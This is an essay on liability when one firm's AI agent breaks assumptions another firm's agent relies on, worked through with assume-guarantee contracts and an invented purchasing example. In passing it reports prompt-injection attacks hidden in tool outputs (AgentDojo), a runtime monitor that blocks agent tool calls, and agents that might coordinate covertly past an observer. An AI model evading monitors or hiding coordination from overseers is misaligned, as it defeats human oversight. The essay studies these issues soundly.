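# Who is responsible when one developer's AI agent breaks the assumptions another developer's agent relies on

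## Environment assumptions and how another developer's agent breaks them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. Most agents now in use contain a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions such as querying a database, sending an email or placing an order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the two working in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the outcome goes back into the model's input, until the task ends. Unlike a program that drafts a single purchase order for a human buyer, a purchasing agent uses this loop and can compare suppliers, ask for quotes, place the order and change its plan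 when a supplier runs out.

Some firms now use agents to deal with other firms. Walmart negotiates with suppliers through an agent from the company Pactum, and Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's claim that its bots have extended payment terms across thousands of those suppliers. Reid and colleagues report that, on the selling side, major retailers run pricing systems that change prices many times a day with no human approving each change. Buying and selling agents have rarely dealt with each other, and the suppliers who negotiate with Pactum's agent are still people. When agents have traded with each other, the stakes have been small. In Project Deal, an experiment inside the AI company Anthropic, agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 without humans taking part in the negotiations, according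 to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). All of those agents ran on Anthropic's own models.

An agent's developer, the firm that builds it and decides how it behaves, designs it around expectations of how the agents it deals with will act. When another developer's agent violates those expectations, somebody loses money. The firms must then settle who should have said what beforehand, who should have been watching, and who pays.

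### What a developer takes for granted

An environment assumption is something a developer takes to be true about its agent's surroundings, such as that a supplier lists prices in dollars, that a message that appears to come from the accounts department really does, or that a quote stays open long enough to act on. Agent design depends on such assumptions. If a developer assumed nothing, its purchasing agent would have to reconfirm every price before every step, and the price could still change a second later.

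Engineers who assemble systems from separately built components can write a component's specification as a pair (E, G), where E is the environment assumptions and G is the guarantees. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines the pair as describing a component whose outputs satisfy G whenever its inputs satisfy E. Under this definition, a component implements the pair correctly if it satisfies "E implies G", and an environment is valid if it satisfies E.

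In logic, "if E then G" is true whenever E is false. A component specified this way therefore counts as correctly built whatever it does in an environment that violates E. Much of the dispute over responsibility arises because a user can suffer a loss from a component that has no defect.

An interface contract pairs environment assumptions with guarantees and is written so that its readers can recognise a breach. A breach occurs when an environment assumption or a guarantee turns out to be false. The contract is an engineering document, separate from any legal agreement between the firms.

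An agent's environment includes other firms' agents. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) defines a component's environment as everything outside it, including all other components, and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) adds that every component can serve as the environment of another. A sales agent is therefore part of a purchasing agent's environment, as the exchange rate is, and the purchasing agent is part of the sales agent's. Unlike the exchange rate, however, each agent has a developer who releases updates and could have promised to keep its behavior steady.

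Some assumptions are easy to overlook. A firm may build a customer-service system for human customers and assume it controls everything in it. Reid and colleagues warn that once a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an independently governed agent, even though the firm changed nothing. They also give a hypothetical coffee order in which the overlooked assumption is about a data format. Both agents handle the same record, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent interprets it as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's as 18 crates on 3 July. Because the record is well formed, neither agent has a reason to stop.

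### A purchase that goes wrong

In this invented example, which later sections return to, a retailer uses a purchasing agent from developer A, and a wholesaler uses a sales agent from developer B. Another firm, integrator C, connected the two agents so that the purchasing agent can request quotes and place orders without a person in between.

Developer A assumes that the wholesaler's quotes hold for 24 hours, and for months they do. Then developer B updates its agent to reprice every hour. The purchasing agent gets a quote of $18 a unit, sells 1,000 units to the retailer's customers at $20, and places its order with the wholesaler some hours later, when the price is $23. At the quoted price, the retailer would have earned 1,000 × ($20 − $18) = $2,000. Instead it loses 1,000 × ($23 − $20) = $3,000, which leaves it $5,000 worse off than it expected.

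In an interface contract, developer A would guarantee that the purchasing agent resells only at a profit (G), assuming quotes hold for 24 hours (E). The purchasing agent followed the same rule before and after the update, and the sales agent also did what its developer wanted. The loss occurred because quotes no longer held for 24 hours after the update.

More firms stand around this purchase than the three with letters.

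| Role | What the firm or person does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model inside an agent | The AI companies whose models A and B use |
| Tool provider | Supplies a service that an agent calls | The firm behind the wholesaler's stock database |
| Agent developer | Builds an agent and decides how it behaves | A and B |
| Integrator | Combines agents or components from several developers into one working system | C |
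| Deployer | Uses the system for its own business | The retailer and the wholesaler |
| Platform operator | Runs the marketplace or network where agents of several firms meet | Nobody, unless the two trade through a marketplace |
| Third party | Has no part in running the system but feels its effects | Customers whose orders the retailer might cancel |

One firm can fill several of these roles, as IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) also notes in the similar list it gives in this Singapore discussion paper. A retailer that builds its own purchasing agent is both developer and deployer, and if it connects that agent to the wholesaler's, it is also the integrator. In the example the roles are separate, so the retailer bears the loss first even though it designed neither agent.

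### Stating, monitoring, answering

"Responsibility" for the 24 hours covers three duties, and different firms may carry them.

Stating the assumption means writing it down and telling the firms that could make it false. Developer A is best placed to do this, since nobody else can see what its design relies on. But even A may not have noticed the assumption, because people seldom realize they are assuming something that has always been true.

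Monitoring means checking, while the agents run, that the assumption still holds. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain that work before release cannot replace monitoring, because a developer cannot confirm an assumption about the environment until that environment is fixed. They propose verifying the guarantee in advance, supposing the assumption holds, and then attaching a monitor that raises an alarm when it does not. The monitor may receive its data through a software library that alters the format, so the developer must also verify that an alarm corresponds to a real violation. For the purchasing agent, the monitor could simply request the price again before each resale. The check must come before the resale, because an alarm an hour after the 1,000 units have gone can only prevent the next loss. Where developers update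 their agents at will, the environment never becomes fixed, so the duty to monitor lasts as long as the agents run.

Answering for the breach means bearing the loss, either by compensating the retailer or by absorbing the $5,000. This duty does not automatically fall on whoever states or monitors the assumption. Developer A could state it, integrator C could agree to monitor it, and developer B could still have to pay. Four variants of the example separate these three duties.

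1. Nobody stated the assumption. Developer A built the 24 hours into its agent because the wholesaler's quotes had always lasted that long, and developer B never heard of it.
2. Developer A stated the assumption in its documentation and sent it to B. Developer B never accepted it.
3. Developer B promised that its agent's quotes would hold for 24 hours. Its update broke the promise.
4. Developer B promised 24 hours subject to stock. The agents of several other firms then placed ordinary orders that together emptied the warehouse, the promise lapsed, and the sales agent repriced to $23. Nobody broke a promise.

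The retailer loses the same $5,000 in every variant, and an environment assumption turns out false each time. Only in variant 3 does a guarantee fail as well. Written interface contracts would let the firms check in advance whether B's guarantee covers A's assumption. Variants 1 and 2 have no guarantee to check. In variant 3, the guarantee fully covers the assumption, but the loss still occurs because B breaks the guarantee, so somebody still has to monitor whether B keeps to it. In variant 4, the words "subject to stock" leave a visible gap, and developer A could have responded by letting its agent resell fewer units before buying.

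Experiments offer some evidence that agents can drain a shared stock. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents harvested a shared resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the agents used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they show that depletion can happen without anyone intending it, but not how often it happens in today's markets.

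### Why separate tests miss the fault

Suppose both developers test carefully. Developer A runs its agent through thousands of purchases against a simulated wholesaler, and every resale earns a profit. Developer B checks that its agent never sells below cost and honours the price displayed at the time of the order. Both agents pass. But A's engineers built the simulated wholesaler with quotes that last 24 hours, which is also what A's agent assumes, so no number of runs against it could expose that assumption.

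Developer A could test its agent better with the real sales agent, but it usually cannot get access to it. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. A firm cannot inspect another firm's agent or place it in its own test environment, so no participant can evaluate the combined system alone. A firm can instead simulate plausible counterparts, but Reid and colleagues concede that this approach depends strongly on the firm's assumptions about how those counterparts work. Even a joint test before launch would have missed B's later update.

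Software engineers knew versions of this problem long before language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to work from 1995 and 2003 on "architectural mismatch" and "feature interaction", in which parts that are valid separately conflict when combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) goes further and proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and a rule by which two of them jointly unlock the third. If one agent can read customer records and another can publish to the web, they can leak the records together even though neither could alone. The paper concludes that validating components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the whole system.

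The proof is sound, but it shows only that pairs can fail, not how often real pairs do, and the paper describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal. The proof also concerns pooled capabilities, whereas the retailer lost money without either agent gaining a capability. Nor does it rule out checking the combined system using written interface contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes an operation, composition, that derives a contract for the combined system from the contracts of its parts. Composition needs written assumptions, so it could not be used in variant 1, which has none.

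Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also claim that agents provably safe alone can behave unsafely in a group, and they calculate how hard it is to test even one. An agent chooses its next action from its context, a record of inputs. If the context holds L entries with k possible values each, a tester who can only run the agent, without reading its code, must in the worst case try k^L + L − 1 contexts before declaring it safe. For ten entries with ten values each, that is more than ten billion. Such worst cases involve contrived agents, and practical testers accept less than exhaustive testing. Franco and Gershenson also discuss a relaxed standard, under which an agent is safe enough if the inputs it is likely to receive lead to a dangerous action with a probability below some small threshold. But for agents that trade with other firms'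 agents, the likely inputs are themselves an environment assumption. When developer B updates its agent, those inputs change, and the probability that developer A measured no longer applies.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation, with recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a separate client in a sealed environment, with private documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. In one family of failures, which matches the retailer's, an agent acts on a wrong or outdated picture of what the other side holds. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a counterpart's factual claim. If the purchasing agent behaved like those agents, it would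 not have asked for the price again unprompted.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that a run's overall score could credit a completed task even when the agents had failed to coordinate or verify properly. A developer who tests only outcomes would pass such an agent, and it would keep passing until the stale fact mattered. The researchers built their scenarios to diagnose failures, so the runs cannot show how common these failures are in commerce. Some agents did better and read the agreed terms back to each other before filing them, which suggests that a developer or a protocol (a shared technical standard for how agents find, call and answer one another) could make this step routine.

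*Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and becomes hard to attribute. There are four competing views on who should be responsible. The first makes each developer responsible for the interface contract it publishes. The second makes the integrator responsible for the combination, since C chose to join the two agents. The third lets the injured party claim from any firm in the chain and leaves the firms to divide the bill. The fourth has the platform operator set and enforce the rules. These views disagree about which firm could have caught the false assumption most cheaply, whether the retailer should have to identify the firm at fault before being paid, and who bears the $5,000 loss when the warehouse is empty but every firm kept its promises.

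## The view that each developer answers for the interface contract it publishes

Under the first view, every developer publishes what its agent assumes and what it guarantees, and those terms determine who is at fault. Developer A would publish that its purchasing agent resells only at a profit, provided that quotes hold for 24 hours. Developer B would publish how long its sales agent's quotes hold. After a loss, the firms would compare the records with the published terms, without having to argue about what a sensible developer should have foreseen.

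The case for this view starts from what each firm controls. Developer A cannot make the wholesaler's quotes last or inspect the sales agent. Engineers who design embedded systems, the computers inside cars and other machines, have the same trouble with parts from outside suppliers. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015), a lecture on contracts in embedded design, assumes that components cannot constrain their environment. A supplier can still specify the environments in which its component works, and the contract separates the component's responsibilities from the environment's. Benveniste and colleagues want these technical contracts to complement the legal ones between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Each supplier then has the information it needs to work alone, and the parts should still fit together at assembly.

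*Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002) argues that a market for software components requires producers and consumers to agree on each party's obligations, how to monitor them and how to assign blame for violations. Firms whose agents meet for a single purchase have even more reason to want fixed terms, since they will not negotiate a legal agreement over a $20 item.

Under this rule, a developer also cannot later invoke an assumption it left out of its published terms. Only developer A can see what its design relies on, so the loss from an unstated assumption falls on the firm that could most easily have written it down.

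### The pair (A, G)

In the theory, a behaviour is a complete record of what happened, which in the example means every quote, price change, order and resale. An interface contract is then a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, those in which the assumptions are true and those in which the guarantees are. (In these formulas A replaces the E of the earlier definition and has nothing to do with developer A.) An agent with the set of behaviours M meets the contract if

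A ∩ M ⊆ G

This is the earlier "E implies G", written with sets.

This definition demands nothing of the agent outside A. *Saturation* writes that freedom into the guarantee by replacing G with

G ∪ ¬A

where ¬A contains every behaviour in which the assumptions are false. The saturated pair admits exactly the same environments and the same agents as the original. For the purchasing agent, the saturated guarantee reads "the agent resells only at a profit, or a quote lapsed within 24 hours". The day on which the retailer lost $3,000 satisfies the second half. Saturation is developer A's defence in formal dress.

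*Refinement* describes when one contract can safely replace another. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

The new agent must accept every environment that the old one accepted and do nothing that the old guarantee excluded. Suppose developer A rebuilds its agent so that it needs quotes to hold for only an hour instead of 24. The new contract refines the old one, because a quote that lasts 24 hours also lasts an hour. Developer B's update introduces hourly repricing. If B had guaranteed that quotes would hold for 24 hours, the update would permit behaviours that the old guarantee G excluded, so the new guarantee G′ would not satisfy G′ ⊆ G. B could discover this before release without consulting anyone.

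Benveniste and colleagues call the benefit independent implementability. If two contracts are compatible and each developer replaces its own with a refinement, the new contracts are also compatible, and their combination refines the old combination. Developers whose new contracts refine their old ones can therefore update whenever they like.

*Composition* gives the contract of two agents working together. For saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the combined contract is

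G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The joint contract for a pair of agents guarantees everything that either agent guarantees. Its assumption is the weakest one that, together with each agent's guarantee, ensures that the other agent's assumption holds. One agent's guarantee can therefore meet all or part of the other's assumption, and the outside world has to meet only what remains.

In variant 3, the sales agent guarantees 24-hour quotes without conditions. If a quote doesn't hold, the sales agent has broken its guarantee, so the combined contract assumes nothing about anyone else. In variant 4, the sales agent guarantees 24-hour quotes on the assumption that stock lasts. Neither agent can ensure this, so it remains in the combined contract as an assumption about the outside world. The monograph *Contracts for System Design* develops the theory at length and aims to give engineers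 definitions they can use without ambiguity.

### From a broken promise to blame

The pair leads to a simple rule for investigators:

1. If the assumption failed, look to whoever supplied that part of the environment.
2. If the assumption held and the guarantee failed, look to the agent's developer.

Investigating a firm does not establish that it is at fault. The investigator asks the same questions about the firm that supplied the environment, whether or not that firm published an interface contract. In variant 3, the purchasing agent's assumption failed, so the investigator turns to the sales agent. The sales agent's guarantee was unconditional and it failed, so the search stops at developer B. In other cases, the investigator runs out of contracts to check before finding a responsible developer.

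Programming-language researchers have automated a rule of this kind. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) begins with a function that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. The caller is at fault if it passes in 5, and the function is at fault if it returns 200.

Blame becomes harder to place once one component passes another a function to call. Normally, developer A's purchasing agent sends a quantity to developer B's sales agent and gets back a price. Developer A is responsible for the quantity and developer B for the price. Now suppose the purchasing agent also passes in a routine for the sales agent to call whenever its price changes. The routine takes the new price in dollars and returns yes or no. Because the sales agent is now the caller, developer B is responsible for the input and developer A for the output. The developer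 whose code supplied the bad value is still at fault, so developer B is to blame if the sales agent passes the price in euros, and developer A is to blame if the routine returns "perhaps".

Findler and Felleisen turn this into a rule of counting. They write the contract of a function g, which takes another function as its input, as

(above 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99

Responsibility for each condition depends on how many arrows it is to the left of. If the number is even, g is responsible, and if it is odd, g's caller is. "Above 9" is to the left of two arrows, so g is at fault if it supplies 0 to the function it received. The first "0 to 99" is to the left of one arrow, so g's caller is at fault if the function it gave g returns −10.

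No checker can test such a function at handover, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a function will always meet its contract. Findler and Felleisen's checker waits until somebody calls the function and there is a value to test. The violation may therefore surface long after the handover and in a different part of the program, so the checker has to report where the contract was set up as well as where it failed. Findler and Felleisen met this problem in DrScheme, a programming environment whose plug-ins register functions that run only when the user opens the preferences window. Agents that exchange routines would also need records of where each contract was set up.

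In *Well-Typed Programs Can't Be Blamed* (2009), Wadler and Findler proved that when a program mixing precisely and loosely typed code goes wrong at a boundary between the two, the blame always lies with the less precisely typed side. A type describes the values that code accepts or returns. Each boundary carries a label p. Blame on p falls on the code inside the boundary, and blame on its negation, p̄, falls on the surrounding code. When a function crosses the boundary, the check on its result keeps p, while the check on its argument gets p̄, because the surrounding code supplies the argument. Negating twice restores p, which matches the even-odd count.

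That theorem does not carry over to language models, though a developer who favours published contracts would like it to, since it would place the blame on firms with vague contracts rather than careful ones. Precisely typed code is blameless because a type checker has examined it before it runs. No comparable check exists for a language model, so a developer can publish a precise contract for one without proving that the agent keeps it.

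Even in programming languages, contract checkers have blamed the wrong party. Some contracts contain assertions that use a function's arguments. Dimoulas, Felleisen and colleagues (2011) compared a lax way of checking these, which misses violations, with a picky one, which finds more but "occasionally blames the wrong module", and proposed a third method that corrects this. Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) found in *Does Blame Shifting Work?* that blame mostly does lead programmers to the bug. In their talk, they also recall that researchers wanted blame in order to narrow the search for an error. A programmer who starts in the wrong module loses some time, but a court or an insurer that relied on the same verdict would charge the retailer's loss to the wrong firm.

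### Monitoring an agent's contract

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that applies assume-guarantee contracts to language-model agents. ContrAgent monitors an agent's tool calls and checks them against rules about order, number and content, such as "no refund before approval". The checks use no language model, so the same record always yields the same verdict. Each contract has an assumption about the environment, which Xiao and colleagues define to include other agents' actions, and a guarantee about the agent.

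While the agent runs, each contract has one of three values. It is IDLE once the assumption has failed for good, meaning that nothing later in the session could make it true. It is FAIL if the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption has not. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, including when the agent still has a duty to perform. In one example, the agent may refund at most $42. If it proposes a $50 refund, the contract goes to FAIL and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. A duty to send a confirmation after each refund stays ACTIVE until the agent sends it, and becomes FAIL if the session ends first.

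These values closely follow the blame rule. An investigator who finds IDLE looks to the environment, and one who finds FAIL looks to the agent's developer. But the final value depends on whether the assumption held over the whole session, so it can hide a fault. Suppose one contract covers a full day. The purchasing agent resells at a loss at 9 a.m., while every quote still holds, and one quote lapses at 3 p.m. A live monitor would report FAIL at 9 a.m., but an investigator who replays the day and reads the final value would find IDLE, even though the lapse had nothing to do with the loss. Developers can avoid this by writing a separate contract for each purchase.

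Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Their agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
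| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The two methods that rely on a language model's judgement blocked forbidden tasks about as well, but they also blocked many permitted ones. On a weaker model, the prompted agent's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

The other benchmarks used recorded runs. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in emails, search results and other tool outputs. Across 22 models, ContrAgent would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version built from the recorded attacks would have cut it to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested that version on the same attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would stop new ones. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent scored 91.8% on a combined measure of precision and recall in detecting unsafe behaviour,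 compared with about 89% for the human baseline.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, shows that an agent can often breach a rule without causing a loss. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. Between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rose to 59%, 26% and 19% across the domains. A breach that harms nobody is a poor reason to make anyone pay, so the blame rule must also require the investigator to show that the breach caused the loss.

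Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software it grew out of. More important for responsibility between firms, none of the four benchmarks tests one developer's agent against another's, and Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and two firms in a dispute might not trust it to do so. The results are good evidence that a program can decide whether one agent kept rules about its own tool calls, but they don't yet show that a program can trace blame from one firm's contract to the next.

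### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A language model can respond differently to the same instruction, so few developers could honestly guarantee that an agent never resells at a loss. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts that hold with a stated probability. They divide an agent's safety into three layers, each of which can use information the previous layer lacked. The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policies before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks whether the agent is certified for its current situation. The functional layer controls execution moment by moment. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The operational layer removes one room from the plan because a clinical procedure is under way there, and the functional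 layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, and the probabilities combine accordingly. The same arithmetic works for a single assumption and a single guarantee. Suppose that quotes lapse early in 5% of purchases and that the purchasing agent fails its guarantee in 2%. The failures can cover at most 5% + 2% = 7% of purchases, so both hold in at least

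0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93

of them. This bound needs no information about whether the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. If developer A measured the 2% only on purchases in which the quotes held, the chain rule of probability gives the exact value,

0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

Out of 1,000 purchases, 50 would have a lapsed quote, and the guarantee would fail in 19 of the other 950. Under the blame rule, whoever supplied the quotes would be responsible for the first 50 failures and developer A for the other 19.

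Those 19 failures are a problem for the view. Developer A promised 98% and delivered 98%, so it broke no promise, even though the 19 purchases failed while their quotes were still valid. A probabilistic guarantee is more honest than an absolute one, but it makes the injured firm's case harder because a single failed purchase no longer proves a breach. Forty failures in 950 would be strong evidence of one, unless they all happened on the same afternoon and may have shared a cause, but a retailer with one failed purchase does not have 950 records to show. A developer could fix this by promising to pay for every failure and setting its price to cover the expected 2%, but it would then owe the money because it had promised to pay, whether or not there was a breach.

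Long chains add to the difficulty. If ten agents work in sequence and each meets its guarantee 98% of the time when the previous one has met its own, the whole chain succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the probabilities from a model's design, and that the usual statistical methods for estimating them assume independent trials, whereas each step of an agent depends on the steps before it. They also note that a developer must measure the probabilities again if it replaces the underlying model, and that layers sharing one model may all fail together. The architecture covers a single agent, and they call extending it to several agents the most important structural work remaining. For the retailer and the wholesaler, the architecture is therefore still a subject of research, though any firm with good measurements can use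 the arithmetic.

### When each agent relies on the other

In the example so far, only the purchasing agent relies on the other agent's guarantee, but real terms often run both ways. The sales agent might guarantee to hold its quotes for 24 hours as long as the purchasing agent orders at most 1,000 units a day. The purchasing agent, which stockpiles when prices fluctuate, might guarantee to stay within that limit as long as the quotes hold. Each guarantee now supplies the other agent's assumption, but this alone doesn't establish that both will hold.

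"If quotes hold, orders stay small" and "if orders stay small, quotes hold" do not together guarantee either outcome, because both statements are true even on a day when quotes lapse and orders are huge. Each developer can then correctly say that its assumption failed, so an investigator who follows the blame rule goes from developer A to developer B and back. Benveniste and colleagues note that such circular reasoning was the main difficulty when computer scientists first worked on formal contracts for behaviour around 1990.

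Ordering the promises in time removes the circularity. The sales agent promises to hold today's quotes if orders stayed small through yesterday, and the purchasing agent promises to keep today's orders small if quotes held through yesterday. On the first day, neither condition can have been broken, so both agents must perform. If both have performed through any given day, both must perform the next day. The first agent to fail therefore breaks its own guarantee, and developers can identify it from the records.

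Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle the circular dependence between promises by certifying them all at once. Their agents learn by trial and error, and a "shield" stops each from taking actions that could break a safety rule. In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. That rules out the best outcome, in which only the first agent chooses 1. Once the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

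In the general method of Adalat and colleagues, each agent may assume that all the others keep their promises. A set of promises is certified if it meets two conditions. First, the promises together must imply the shared safety rule. Second, each agent must have a list of permitted actions in the starting state, and every combination of permitted actions must lead to a state where suitable lists exist again. Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents then stay safe as long as they keep to their lists. Although the agents' assumptions depend on each other, the reasoning is sound because the certificate covers the starting state and every later step. Earlier work by Brorholt and colleagues avoided this circularity by placing agents in an order and letting each rely only on those before it.

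This kind of certification requires someone to have every agent's promises and a finite model of the environment they share. The agents in these experiments were a team with a common reward, but a retailer and a wholesaler have opposed interests and no common certifier. The proof also allows contracts to change only between episodes, the separate rounds in which the agents act. Developer B's update arrived while a quote was open, when a change would void the certificate.

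### Harm with every promise kept

A well-known objection to judging each developer by its own contract is that harm can occur even when every agent stays within its specification. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional" for this reason, in line with the earlier proof about pooled capabilities. They add that agents may coordinate in ways that look harmless even to an observer who sees every message. Comparing the records with the published terms would then reveal no breach. They acknowledge that the structure of such systems permits these threats but that few people have yet observed them, so hidden coordination is a possible weakness of the rule more than a documented one. However, the warehouse in variant 4 ends up empty without any hidden coordination.

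A defender of interface contracts can reply that such harm only proves the contracts incomplete. Under the first of Adalat and colleagues' conditions, if the agents kept every promise and the harm still occurred, the promises together did not imply the safety rule, so a clause was missing. In the two-agent example, "each agent chooses 0 or 1" needed a further clause specifying which agent has to choose 0.

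After any harm, someone can say that a fuller contract would have prevented it. Responsibility depends on whether a developer could have written the missing clause beforehand, and which developer. Contracts can miss a lot even when they are based on written procedures. Xiao and colleagues built contracts from the procedures supplied with SOPBench's customer-service tasks, then replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something unsafe. The contracts caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about its most influential input raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts. Two firms that have never written a joint procedure will presumably miss more.

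Developers also cannot complete their own contracts just by being cautious. A promise that is safe whatever the other agents do may forbid nearly everything useful, as the example of the two agents stuck at 0 shows. In three of the six environments that Adalat and colleagues tested, no set of separate permissions could satisfy the chosen safety rule. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without a promise from the holders, the runner must allow for one of them stepping off, so it never enters. It can enter if the holders promise to stay until it reaches the goal, but that promise is useful only because of what the runner intends to do, so a holder's developer who knew nothing about the runner would have no reason to write it.

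The defender's reply therefore saves the theory but somewhat weakens the view. Published contracts can prevent this kind of harm if somebody looks at the combination and asks for the missing clause, but a rule that judges each developer by its own published terms makes nobody responsible for doing so. The rule also assumes that developers can put their assumptions into words, which is a separate difficulty.

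### The verdict in the four variants

In variant 1, nobody stated the 24 hours. When a developer publishes a guarantee without assumptions, the assumption set A contains every behaviour, so ¬A is empty and saturation provides no defence. If developer A told the retailer that its agent resells only at a profit and added no condition, developer A answers for the loss. This is sensible because only developer A could have known what its agent relied on. If developer A published no guarantee either, the retailer has no promise to invoke and bears the loss. A careful retailer would refuse to use an agent that came without a guarantee.

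In variant 2, developer A stated the assumption that quotes stay open for 24 hours, but developer B never accepted it. The failure traces back to developer B, which had not guaranteed that quotes would stay open that long. Both developers are therefore within their published terms, and the retailer bears the loss. Composing the two contracts would have exposed the gap, because the combined contract would include the assumption that something outside the two agents keeps the quotes open, when only the sales agent can do that.

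The view is weakest here, because a developer can avoid blame by assuming a great deal. Developer A could publish forty assumptions that no counterpart has accepted and be at fault for almost nothing. Under the theory, a contract is invalid only if no environment could satisfy its assumptions. Competition might limit this better, but only where buyers read the contracts. Those buyers could use refinement to compare agents, since an agent that assumes less and guarantees at least as much is the better product.

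The view applies most directly to variant 3. Developer B guaranteed 24 hours and its update broke the guarantee, so developer B answers for the loss. It could have foreseen the breach by checking whether the new contract refined the old one, and the retailer can prove the breach with a quote and two timestamps.

In variant 4, the sales agent's promise lapsed when stock ran out. The search traces the failure from the purchasing agent's assumption to the sales agent's, and then to several other firms whose agents placed ordinary orders. None of those firms had promised anyone to leave stock in the warehouse, so the search ends there and the retailer bears the loss. Yet anyone who had composed the two contracts beforehand would have found "stock lasts" among the remaining assumptions and could have bought the units before reselling them. Integrator C, which connected the agents, was well placed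 to do this, but it owes nothing under this view because it published no agent.

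## The view that the integrator answers for the combination

Developer A knew that its purchasing agent needed quotes to hold for 24 hours, and developer B knew how often its sales agent repriced, but neither could see the other's design. Integrator C dealt with both firms and had to learn something about each agent to connect them. C could have asked A what the purchasing agent relied on and B how long a quote lasted, and noticed that the two were incompatible. On this view, C is therefore responsible for the mismatch.

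C could also have acted on what it learned, because it decides whether to connect the agents, which messages pass between them and whether anything checks those messages. Developer A, by contrast, could have protected its agent only by guarding against every kind of seller, including the many that never reprice within a day. If C is paid to connect the agents but bears none of the loss when they clash, it has little reason to look for the clause missing from their published terms. Making C responsible for the combination gives it that job, which nobody has when each developer answers only for its own terms.

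### How carmakers check parts made for no particular car

Car manufacturing has a written procedure for this. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers parts such as microcontrollers and communication software, which suppliers sell to many customers without knowing which vehicle will use them. The standard's term for such a part is "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how a carmaker or other buyer should use one when the part is software.

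The supplier has no vehicle from which to derive safety requirements, so it assumes some and designs the part to meet them. It also lists "assumptions of use", the conditions the buyer has to fulfil. Both go into a safety manual, and the supplier assembles the evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements. According to ZVEI, the part fulfils those requirements only if all the applicable assumptions of use hold. In the earlier pair (E, G), the assumptions of use are E and the assumed requirements are G.

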